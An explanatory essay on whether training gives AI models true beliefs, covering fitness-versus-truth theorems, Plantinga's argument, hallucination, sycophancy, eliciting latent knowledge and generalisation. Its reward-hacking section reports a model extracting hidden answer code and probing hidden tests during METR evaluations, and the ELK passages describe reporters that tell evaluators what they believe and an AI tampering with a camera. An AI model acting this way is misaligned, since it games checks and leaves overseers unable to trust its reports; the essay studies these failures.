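The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues reject even the direct bridge. They think human perception resembles a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the computer but look nothing like its circuits. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that an action's payoff depends on the organism, its current state and the type of action, as well as on the world. A perceptual system tuned to payoffs can therefore differ from one tuned to the truth.

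*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) presents a theorem showing that a "fitness" strategy does consistently better than a "truth" strategy. The truth strategy uses perception to estimate the most likely state of the world, then chooses the action that has the highest payoff in that state. The fitness strategy skips this estimate and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

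Suppose that 60% of red berries are nutritious and worth 5, and the other 40% are poisonous and worth −20. Brown berries are always worth 1. An agent following the truth strategy judges that a red berry is probably nutritious, compares 5 with 1 and eats it. On average it loses 5, because 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5. An agent following the fitness strategy eats the brown berry and gains 1.

The mathematics is sound, but the truth strategy loses here because it discards information. An animal that accurately represented both possibilities and their chances, and chose by expected payoff, would also eat the brown berry. So the theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is a poor policy, but not that animals do better if they represent the world falsely.

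Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. In the earlier simulations where perception tuned to payoffs beat accurate perception, the simulated animals had only one task. Real animals have many goals and use the same eyes for all of them. A person may want a branch for firewood, as a weapon or as a walking stick, but the branch looks the same whatever the goal.

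Their example is a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were its only goal, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, since both are bad for eggs. Now suppose it also hunts shrimp that are commoner in saltier water, and that there are four levels of salinity with these payoffs:

| Salinity | Laying eggs | Hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (freshest) | 1 | 0 |
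| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 (saltiest) | 1 | 6 |

The frog sees only two colours, and each colour covers two levels. It can always choose between a pool of each colour, and it knows from experience which colour is better for each task. Its average payoffs then depend on how the colours divide up the levels:

| How the colours divide the levels | Laying eggs | Hunting | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
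| By order: 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| By egg-laying payoff: 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A frog that only lays eggs does better seeing colours based on payoff. Once hunting makes up more than a third of its choices, it does better seeing colours that follow the real order of salinity. Berke and colleagues found in simulations that the difference between perception tuned to payoffs and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

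The result requires the frog's colours to stay the same when its goal changes. If the frog could switch between the two schemes, it would earn 3 from laying eggs and 5 from hunting, which is better than either scheme alone. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is largely inflexible in this way. A trained language model only partly fits this assumption. Its parameters are the same for every task, but the wording of a request can change how it represents everything that follows.

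In the preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a general version of this result. An agent sorts states of the world under labels in one fixed way and must use those labels to estimate payoffs in many tasks. If it has enough labels, the best sorting separates every pair of states whose payoffs differ in any task. If it has too few, merging two states adds more error the more their payoffs differ, averaged over the tasks. For the frog, if both tasks are equally common, the mean squared error is 1 when the colours follow salinity and 2.5 when they follow egg-laying payoffs. With four colours, the error could be zero.

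Dalla Riva calls this kind of accuracy "ecological veridicality", which is weaker than accuracy about everything. If no task distinguishes two states, the agent can merge them without performing worse. Plantinga's tribe can therefore stay wrong about who made the tigers, since none of its tasks depends on the answer. Dalla Riva also proves that natural selection approaches the best scheme that mutation can reach. He raises the same question about gradient descent, but his convergence proofs concern evolving populations. For a trained network, the theorem describes what the best solution would be like, but training may not find it.

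### Why broad competence requires a model of the world

An agent needs more than perception to succeed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that if an agent keeps making nearly the best decisions when conditions change in many ways, an observer can use those decisions to work out an approximate model of the causes and effects that matter to the agent's payoff. The closer the decisions are to the best ones, the more accurate this model must be, and for a perfect agent it is exact.

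The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose carrying an umbrella reduces the agent's utility by 1 and getting wet reduces it by 4, so it is worth carrying one when the chance of rain is above one quarter. An experimenter makes it rain artificially on a known share of days and tells the agent the share. If a good agent starts carrying an umbrella when that share reaches 10%, it must be treating the natural chance of rain as about one in six, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25. By repeating this with other variables, the experimenter can recover the rest of the model.

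The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of variables and that the agent knows how conditions have changed. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the other variables that the payoff depends on, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The best decision must differ between conditions, since an agent that should always do the same thing needs no model. Even then, there are rare exceptions in which the probabilities happen to balance exactly.

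In 2025 Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals over many steps and whose actions can change the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, the rules don't change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. They also assume that for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

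Suppose the agent must press a lever 100 times and choose between two goals, having a light come on at most k times or having it come on more than k times. If a good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 30 or less and "at most k" when k is 31 or more, it must be treating the chance of the light coming on as roughly 30%. Longer goals allow a more precise estimate, because the margin of error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the goal's length. An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a model of these chances.

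These theorems make it much harder to see how Paul could keep succeeding with his false belief about tigers. If he thinks running away is the best way to pet a tiger, he will do badly as soon as he wants to hunt one, hide from one or warn a friend. To achieve all these goals, he would need beliefs that fit the tiger's real behaviour, whatever else he believed about it.

But the theorems are conditional. They show that an agent with broad competence must have a model of the world, but not whether gradient descent or natural selection will produce broad competence. "Having a model" means only that the agent's choices contain the information about the world. Whether researchers can find such models inside trained networks is a separate question. The theorems also don't cover an agent's beliefs on matters that make no difference to its goals.

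### From a low probability to a reason for doubt

Even if reliable faculties are improbable given naturalism and evolution, as Plantinga claims, Fitelson and Sober deny his conclusion that naturalists therefore have a reason to doubt their own faculties. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it shouldn't conclude that she has misread the card. They say that naturalists may have other reasons to believe that their faculties are reliable, and that Plantinga assumes they have none. We could also doubt that at least 90% of our beliefs are true without having to doubt that at least half of them are.

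In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) concedes an error in a preliminary argument that Fitelson and Sober had also criticised, but maintains that his main argument is unaffected. To support that argument, he describes a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of the instruments unreliable. You don't know how likely it is that yours works, and if you have no other information about the temperature, you shouldn't trust it. Plantinga thinks a naturalist is in the same position about her own mind.

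You can check a thermometer by comparing it with another one, but Plantinga argues that nobody can check all their own faculties this way at once. If a naturalist had her reliability tested in a laboratory, she would have to trust her eyes to read the results and her reason to interpret them. Plantinga quotes the philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

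Fitelson and Sober accept that naturalists can't prove their faculties reliable without using them, but point out that theists can't either. A theist who trusts her reason because God designed it has used her reason to reach that conclusion. Plantinga would answer that a theist doesn't need a proof, because her beliefs about her origins gave her no reason for doubt. The dispute then depends on whether a low probability that our faculties are reliable is enough to create doubt. The card example suggests that it isn't enough when there is other evidence, and people ordinarily regard their experience of seeing, remembering and working things out as very good evidence. Plantinga can still reply that this evidence comes from the faculties themselves. But if that disqualifies the evidence, no discovery about our origins could restore our confidence, because we would have to use our faculties to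 make it.

### Testing a trained model from outside

Plantinga's question can also be asked about training. If gradient descent produced a model by lowering a loss, how likely are the model's answers to be true? For many kinds of problem, nobody may know before testing the model. The model is then like the radio-like device that a space traveller finds on a distant planet in another of Plantinga's examples. The device produces English sentences about matters she knows nothing about, such as the weather in Beijing and whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. She has no idea who made it or why, so she shouldn't believe the sentences. *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000) adds the qualification that this holds "in the absence of investigation".

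Engineers can test a model without trusting it by choosing 300 problems at random from a stated range and checking its answers by other means. If the model gets all of them right, its error rate in that range is probably below 1%, because a model with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The engineers do rely on their own faculties, as does anyone who checks a thermometer. If Plantinga's argument undermines the engineers' results, it also undermines everything else that naturalists believe, so it gives no special reason to distrust trained models.

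As with Roxanne's fuel gauge, though, the model can't be used to check itself. A second model trained on the same data is a better check, but it may make the same errors. A proof checker, a measurement or a person who works out the answer separately provides much stronger evidence.

Training can also reduce the gap between belief and behaviour on which Plantinga's argument relies. Natural selection acts on what Paul does, and his beliefs affect his survival only through his actions, so he can run from the tiger for a mistaken reason and still survive. When a training objective compares a model's answer with the correct one, the answer is the behaviour, so a false answer directly lowers the model's score. How far this protects a model from error depends on how reliably its training objective rewards truth.

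The investigation works less well for claims that nobody can check. The traveller can check what the radio says about the weather in Beijing, but probably not what it says Caesar had for breakfast. If the radio is right about the weather in a thousand cities, she has good reason to trust its next weather report, but not necessarily its claims about Caesar, because it may have produced those in a completely different way.

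## What training objectives reward

A false answer lowers a model's score only if the scoring procedure detects that it is false. Next-token loss compares the model's output with what somebody wrote, a reward model estimates what somebody would prefer, and an automatic check applies an answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker. Imagining what a model with the best possible score would write is one way to see how far each procedure favours truth. Real training never reaches that score, but it pushes models towards it.

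### Predicting what people write

Suppose 70% of texts that name Australia's capital correctly give Canberra and 30% give Sydney. If a model assigns probability q to Canberra and 1 − q to Sydney, its average loss on that word is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to Canberra | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.154 |
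| 99% | 1.389 | 0.778 |

More confidence in the true answer makes the loss worse beyond 70%, and a model that was certain of Canberra would have an infinite loss. The same holds in general. Let p(x) be the share of texts that contain x, and p̂(x) the probability the model gives it. Since −log p̂(x) = −log p(x) + log(p(x)/p̂(x)), averaging over the texts gives:

average loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text.

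The entropy is the average of −log p(x). It measures how unpredictable the text is, and training can't change it. The divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p̂(x)), which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the text exactly. So a model reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the distribution of what people write. If that model samples its answers from its probabilities, it names Sydney 30% of the time. If it instead always gives the most probable answer, it always names Canberra, but it also repeats the falsehood on any question that most writers get wrong.

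The training objective rewards accuracy somewhat more than the overall error rate in the texts suggests, because the model's probabilities depend on the preceding text. If half the texts are reference works that name Sydney as Australia's capital 2% of the time, and the other half are casual posts that do so 58% of the time, the overall error rate is 30%. But after a passage that reads like an encyclopedia, the ideal model would name Sydney only 2% of the time. To do this, it needs information about which writers are careful and what they would say. It may still give the wrong answer when continuing a casual post, just as a novelist who knows the capital may have a character get it wrong.

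Some theoretical work defines facts without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is whatever the distribution of documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. This definition is convenient for proving theorems about learning, but under it a correct new theorem would be a hallucination and a mistake in Wikipedia would be a fact.

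### Mistakes that true texts don't prevent

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining would produce hallucinations, in the ordinary sense of plausible falsehoods, even if every training text were true. A model that matched error-free text exactly would make no errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that:

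error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements really occur.

The model can make two kinds of sorting mistake. If it accepts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements, it gives them very little probability, and a well-calibrated model must have put the missing probability on errors. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake affects only half the mixture. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling some probabilities up or down.

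Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects a person with a date and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. If texts that answer the question nearly always give a date, a model that has never seen the right one minimises its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365, which gives a loss of about 5.9. If it put 99% on "I don't know" and spread the rest over the dates, its loss would be about 10.5. Kalai and colleagues infer that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of 100 butterflies in a net are each the only one of their species in the net, the next butterfly caught has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species that isn't in the net.

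That result is about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't work out by reasoning. Most reasoning problems aren't like that. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought, counts letters reliably.

### Why grading encourages guessing

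A student who doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing if wrong answers and blanks both score 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade language models this way, with no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Suppose one of eight attempts at a problem is a lucky guess, six are wrong guesses and one admits ignorance. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If training weights each attempt by its score minus the average, the lucky guess gets +0.875 and the others get −0.125, including the one that admits ignorance. This may partly explain why pretrained models are often well calibrated and later versions less so, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.

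As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). If a correct answer earns 1 point, a model with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average by answering. This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if p is above 75%. Answering would lose 0.6 points on average when p is 60%, and gain 0.6 when p is 90%.

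This change is sensible because it rewards a model for being accurate about its own reliability. But it works only where the grader has the right answers, because the model's confidence is scored against the grader's verdict, which may be wrong.

### Pleasing the evaluator

Training on human approval makes this problem worse because it can reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they already believe or would like to hear. Suppose raters are mistaken on 5% of questions and always prefer the answer that matches their own view. A model that always tells the truth wins their approval on 95% of questions, while a model that always agrees with them wins it on every question. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which someone asks a supposedly honest model for a superintelligent insight and is told that their outgroup causes all problems.

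Adding raters reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If five raters each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, but voting can't correct a misconception that all five share. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a model that learns their feedback faithfully also learns their errors. He is probably right about many of them. But raters can also look things up, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training after pretraining reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Training on raters' approval favours true answers to the extent that raters can recognise them.

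*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast people like. Those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would need information about the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, so the engineers add a reporter, a component they train to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

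| Case | Reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out | Reporter that predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond plainly safe | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Obvious theft | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Undetectable swap | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Christiano and colleagues call these reporters the direct translator and the human simulator. Training covers only cases like the top two rows, so both have the same loss. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

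Rewarding reporters whose answers respond more to the predictor's internal state could fail to separate an honest reporter from the human simulator, even though the human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being any more honest.

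Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the system itself considers most probable. They assume a system that does as well as possible on its objective under every condition in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, any such system will give the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally successful systems may still produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgements. For example, a model trained to judge programs that an engineer can check might learn to recognise either correct programs or programs the engineer would call correct, and these differ only when a bug is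 too subtle for the engineer to see.

The second result is that honesty isn't guaranteed, which is a much weaker claim than that dishonesty is likely. Gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translating is the most natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, but they also describe cases where simulating a person would be simpler. The theorem covers only training that evaluates a system by its behaviour, so methods that look inside the system might do better. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system is truthful whenever it is honest. In such cases the remaining difficulty is getting the system to report what it has inferred.

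### When the check can be fooled

Automatic checks avoid errors that come from people's misconceptions. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats alignment as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that engineers train on. It presents mathematics as a favourable case because people can specify correctness precisely and verify it independently, though it grants that some rewards in mathematical training are imperfect.

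A check that looks only at the final answer is imperfect because it can reward a faulty method. Asked to simplify 16/64, a model might strike out both 6s and write 1/4. The method is invalid, but the answer is right, so the attempt earns the full reward and the update makes its steps more probable. The same method works for 26/65, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. On a varied set of fractions it fails much more often than it succeeds, so training will usually discourage it. A flaw that never affects the answer, such as the student's miscounted list in the sum from 1 to n, could persist however many problems the model trains on.

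A proof checker rejects the cancelled 6s because it examines every line, but it can't detect that someone wrote down the wrong problem. If a person accidentally leaves out a condition, they may get a flawless proof of something trivial. Unit tests are weaker still because they cover only the inputs someone thought of. A program that stores the expected outputs passes them as easily as one that computes the outputs. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting such weaknesses.

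In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions of its work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

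| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so even GPT-5.6's rank depends on the scoring rule. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

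These were tests, so they don't show what led the model to cheat. But if a training run scored cheating as success, it would reward this behaviour. Penalising it helps only when somebody notices, so the highest-scoring model would still cheat wherever nobody could tell. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

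### Why false beliefs may be easier to correct than bad goals

A model that extracts hidden source code must have accurate information about the computer it is running on, but it uses that information for something the testers didn't want. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training will generally go wrong in this direction. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, "reality hits back", and gradient descent corrects the error. But nothing corrects an unwanted goal that leads to the same behaviour in training as the intended one. Yudkowsky points to humans, who learned enough about the world to reach the Moon but also use contraception, although natural selection favoured reproduction. In *A central AI alignment problem*, his colleague Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work well far outside their training environments but their alignment fails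 to carry over.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting every key was always a good idea. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it competently collected many keys that it couldn't use.

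The asymmetry isn't quite as clean as Yudkowsky suggests. Training also leaves false beliefs uncorrected when they don't affect the score, as with the belief of Plantinga's tribe about who made the tigers. And in pretraining, a language model's predictions are scored against text. A model that predicts "Canberra" where the writer put "Sydney" gets a worse loss, so training corrects the model's picture of what people write.

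Even so, the argument has some merit, because facts constrain one another in a way that goals don't. A system that adds 7 and 5 to get 13 will make mistakes in every longer sum that contains this step, so training has many chances to correct it. But an agent that pursues keys for their own sake can have a perfectly accurate map of where the keys and boxes are, so improving the map need not correct the goal.

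Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with humans. He estimates that a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genome. In most species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once human culture could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Pope thinks this explains the sudden growth in human abilities. He points out that engineers don't train AI systems by running billions of learning steps inside each step of an outer process and then deleting the result. He allows that AI systems might improve quickly by other routes, such as doing AI research, but expects alignment to carry over fairly well in those cases.

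Pope's reply seriously weakens the evidence from evolution, but it doesn't settle Yudkowsky's more general point, which depends only on whether the objective can distinguish a good goal from a bad one. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, addresses that question more directly. The optimist says that natural selection gave our ancestors very sparse feedback, whereas engineers can train a model on billions of examples of exactly what they want. The pessimist replies that the model has been optimised to seem good to its trainers. He also mentions farmers who bred from the chickens that laid the most eggs in each coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay fewer.

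More examples rule out more unwanted goals only if they include cases where the goals lead to different behaviour and somebody scores those cases correctly. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

The asymmetry suggests that training can make a model very good at working out what is true, particularly about things that affect its score, but it gives much less assurance that the model will report what it has worked out.

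### Questions without an answer key

Philosophical questions usually have no answer key, so training objectives reward something other than correctness. Suppose that 60% of what philosophers write about free will defends the view that it is compatible with determinism. An ideal text predictor would defend that view about 60% of the time. A model optimised only for approval would defend it to readers who already held it and attack it to readers who didn't. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could not be applied, because no program can check whether the conclusion is correct.

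If someone writes a philosophical argument in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. Engineers could use one to check the argument that gradient descent can't produce reasoning, for instance, but not to determine whether a cause must have whatever it gives its effect. Anyone who rejects the conclusion can treat the valid argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

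*Alignment via Generalization* proposes replacing the single objective with a family of proxies, each with its own loss, data and threshold for acceptable performance. For philosophy, these might include valid inference, fair summaries of opposing views and consistent answers to reworded questions. A model that met all these standards would avoid much bad philosophy. But many philosophers who meet them disagree about free will, so the standards would not show which of them is right.

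A few philosophical questions have later become testable. Philosophers argued for more than two thousand years about whether matter consists of atoms, until physicists found ways to check. Engineers could train a model only on texts from before such a discovery and see whether it favoured the answer that turned out to be correct. This would test the model's judgement, although the questions scientists eventually settle may be quite unlike those they never settle.

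Colleagues and referees can check a human philosopher's logic, but not whether she is right about free will. Readers therefore follow her argument and judge it for themselves, and they can do the same with a model's argument. But if the model's training rewarded approval, it favoured arguments that people find convincing, including bad ones, so the fact that a reader is convinced is weaker evidence that the argument is good.

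## Whether success in training carries over to new problems

A training set contains only a tiny share of the problems that people will later give a model. There are about 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers of up to eight digits, so a model trained on a million different sums has covered one in ten billion of them. If it also adds the other pairs correctly, it has generalised, which means performing correctly on cases outside its training data. Without generalisation, even an objective that rewarded only true answers would produce something like Block's machine, which looks up stored replies.

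### How many examples are enough

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to work out how far a learner can trust a rule that has been right so far. In the simplest case, the learner has a fixed list H of candidate rules, receives examples drawn at random from some source, and picks any rule that fits all of them. With a confidence of at least 1 − d, the chosen rule will be wrong on less than a share e of new cases if the number of examples is at least:

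(ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and e = d = 0.01, the formula gives (69.3 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,400 examples.

A rule with an error rate above 1% gets a random example right less than 99% of the time, so its chance of getting 7,400 in a row right is below 5 in 10³³. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidate rules, so the chance that any rule this inaccurate fits all the examples is still below 1%. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 70 to the number of examples needed, which grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

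The proof does not depend on how the learner finds its rule or whether it understands why the rule works. A process without any understanding can therefore produce a rule that works on untried cases.

For a large network, though, the formula is almost useless if every setting of the parameters counts as a separate rule. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, so it would need nearly eight trillion examples. The formula is more useful if rules are grouped by how briefly they can be described. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so if training finds a rule with such a description, 7,400 examples are enough, however many parameters the network has. This fits the earlier point about no-free-lunch theorems, that learning succeeds when the problem has a pattern and the learner favours simple patterns. But engineers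 rarely know how short a description of what a network has learned could be, so they test it on new cases.

In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant later treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In this model, a genome is a rule for responding to the environment, and the only feedback is how well the rule performs overall. He asked which rules a population of realistic size could acquire in a realistic number of generations, and found that it could acquire some simple ones but not others.

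Both the guarantee and the test on fresh cases require new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a model trains only on sums of numbers below 1,000. Ordinary addition fits every example, but so does a rule that uses only the last three digits of each number. More examples of this kind would not distinguish the two rules, because they agree on all sums of numbers below 1,000. But for 1,234 + 1, the second rule gives 235 instead of 1,235.

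The rule that training finds depends on the network and the problem, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) illustrates. On Block World, a task that involves rearranging stacks of blocks, a small language model called T5 solved 97% of the validation puzzles and 81% of larger ones after further training on the task. GPT-2, another small model, solved at most 25% of the validation puzzles and none of the larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, even T5 solved only 11% of the validation puzzles and none of the larger ones.

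### A rule with no slope leading to it

The guarantee also assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits its examples, which gradient descent sometimes can't. Under a parity rule, for example, a lamp might light when an odd number of certain switches in a row of 30 are up. The learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is lit, but isn't told which switches count.

If the learner has identified all the relevant switches except one, its prediction is right when the missing switch is down and wrong when it is up, so it does no better than chance. Every other wrong choice of switches also does no better than chance. The lock in the earlier example displayed how many digits were correct, so each flip gave a clue. For a parity rule, the display would show the same number for every wrong combination.

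*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) compares the slopes of the error for every possible parity rule on n switches, with the network's parameters held fixed. The average squared distance of these slopes from their mean is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. For 30 switches, 2ⁿ is about a billion, so the slope is almost the same whichever switches the rule depends on. Making the network deeper or wider does not solve this problem. In the paper's experiments, a network large enough to represent any parity rule did no better than guessing at around 30 switches after a reasonable training time.

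The examples contain plenty of information about the rule. There are 2³⁰ candidate rules, so by Valiant's formula, about 2,500 examples are enough for 1% error at 99% confidence. Solving for the rule with algebra takes even fewer, because each example gives an equation about which switches count, and 30 independent equations determine the rule. Gradient descent fails here because the slope it follows contains almost none of this information.

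This is strong evidence about ordinary training, but it does not prove that gradient descent can never learn parity. The formal results assume slightly inaccurate slopes, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the rule from the slopes on a list of random inputs. Most useful problems are also easier to learn than parity because improvements show up in the score. A program that handles nearly every kind of input correctly usually passes more tests than one that handles half of them.

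Intermediate steps can give gradient descent the slope it otherwise lacks. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split the parity problem into a tree of smaller problems that each combine two earlier values. If 32 of 64 switches count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of switches but only 2,016 possible pairs at the first step, and gradient descent can detect the right pair. When training supplies the correct result of every earlier step, a simple transformer can learn any parity rule in a single update, given enough examples.

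They also compared four ways of training on 100,000 examples:

| Training | Result with 32 relevant inputs out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Scores only the final answer | No progress |
| Scores every step, but builds on the model's own earlier steps | Steps improve, final answer stays at chance |
| Scores every step and supplies the correct earlier ones | Solved |
| Scores every step and blocks later ones until earlier ones are informative | Solved |

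Scoring the steps wasn't enough when the model had to continue from its own mistakes. Kim and Suzuki also gave the network a built-in operation for combining two values, so it only had to learn which values to combine.

Whoever labels the intermediate steps must already know which switches count, so this method can teach a network a known parity rule but can't discover an unknown one. Human text helps language models in a similar way, since a worked solution shows the steps of a method that training on final answers might never find. In Valiant's account, natural selection can't acquire arbitrary parity rules either, but people can solve such problems with algebra. A trained model could do the same in its chain of thought, because the limit applies to what training can find, not to what the finished network can compute.

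### When puzzles get longer

A model that has learned a method should be able to use it on larger problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simulator checked every move the models proposed.

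Shojaee and colleagues tested models including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of different sizes. All of the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed generalisable reasoning.

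Lawsen (2025) raised three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. Listing the moves for a large puzzle could exceed the output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to save space. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have scored. When he asked several models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

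The objection about length doesn't explain where the models failed. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last column shows how often a solver that got 1% of its moves wrong would finish the whole list without a mistake.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
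| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |

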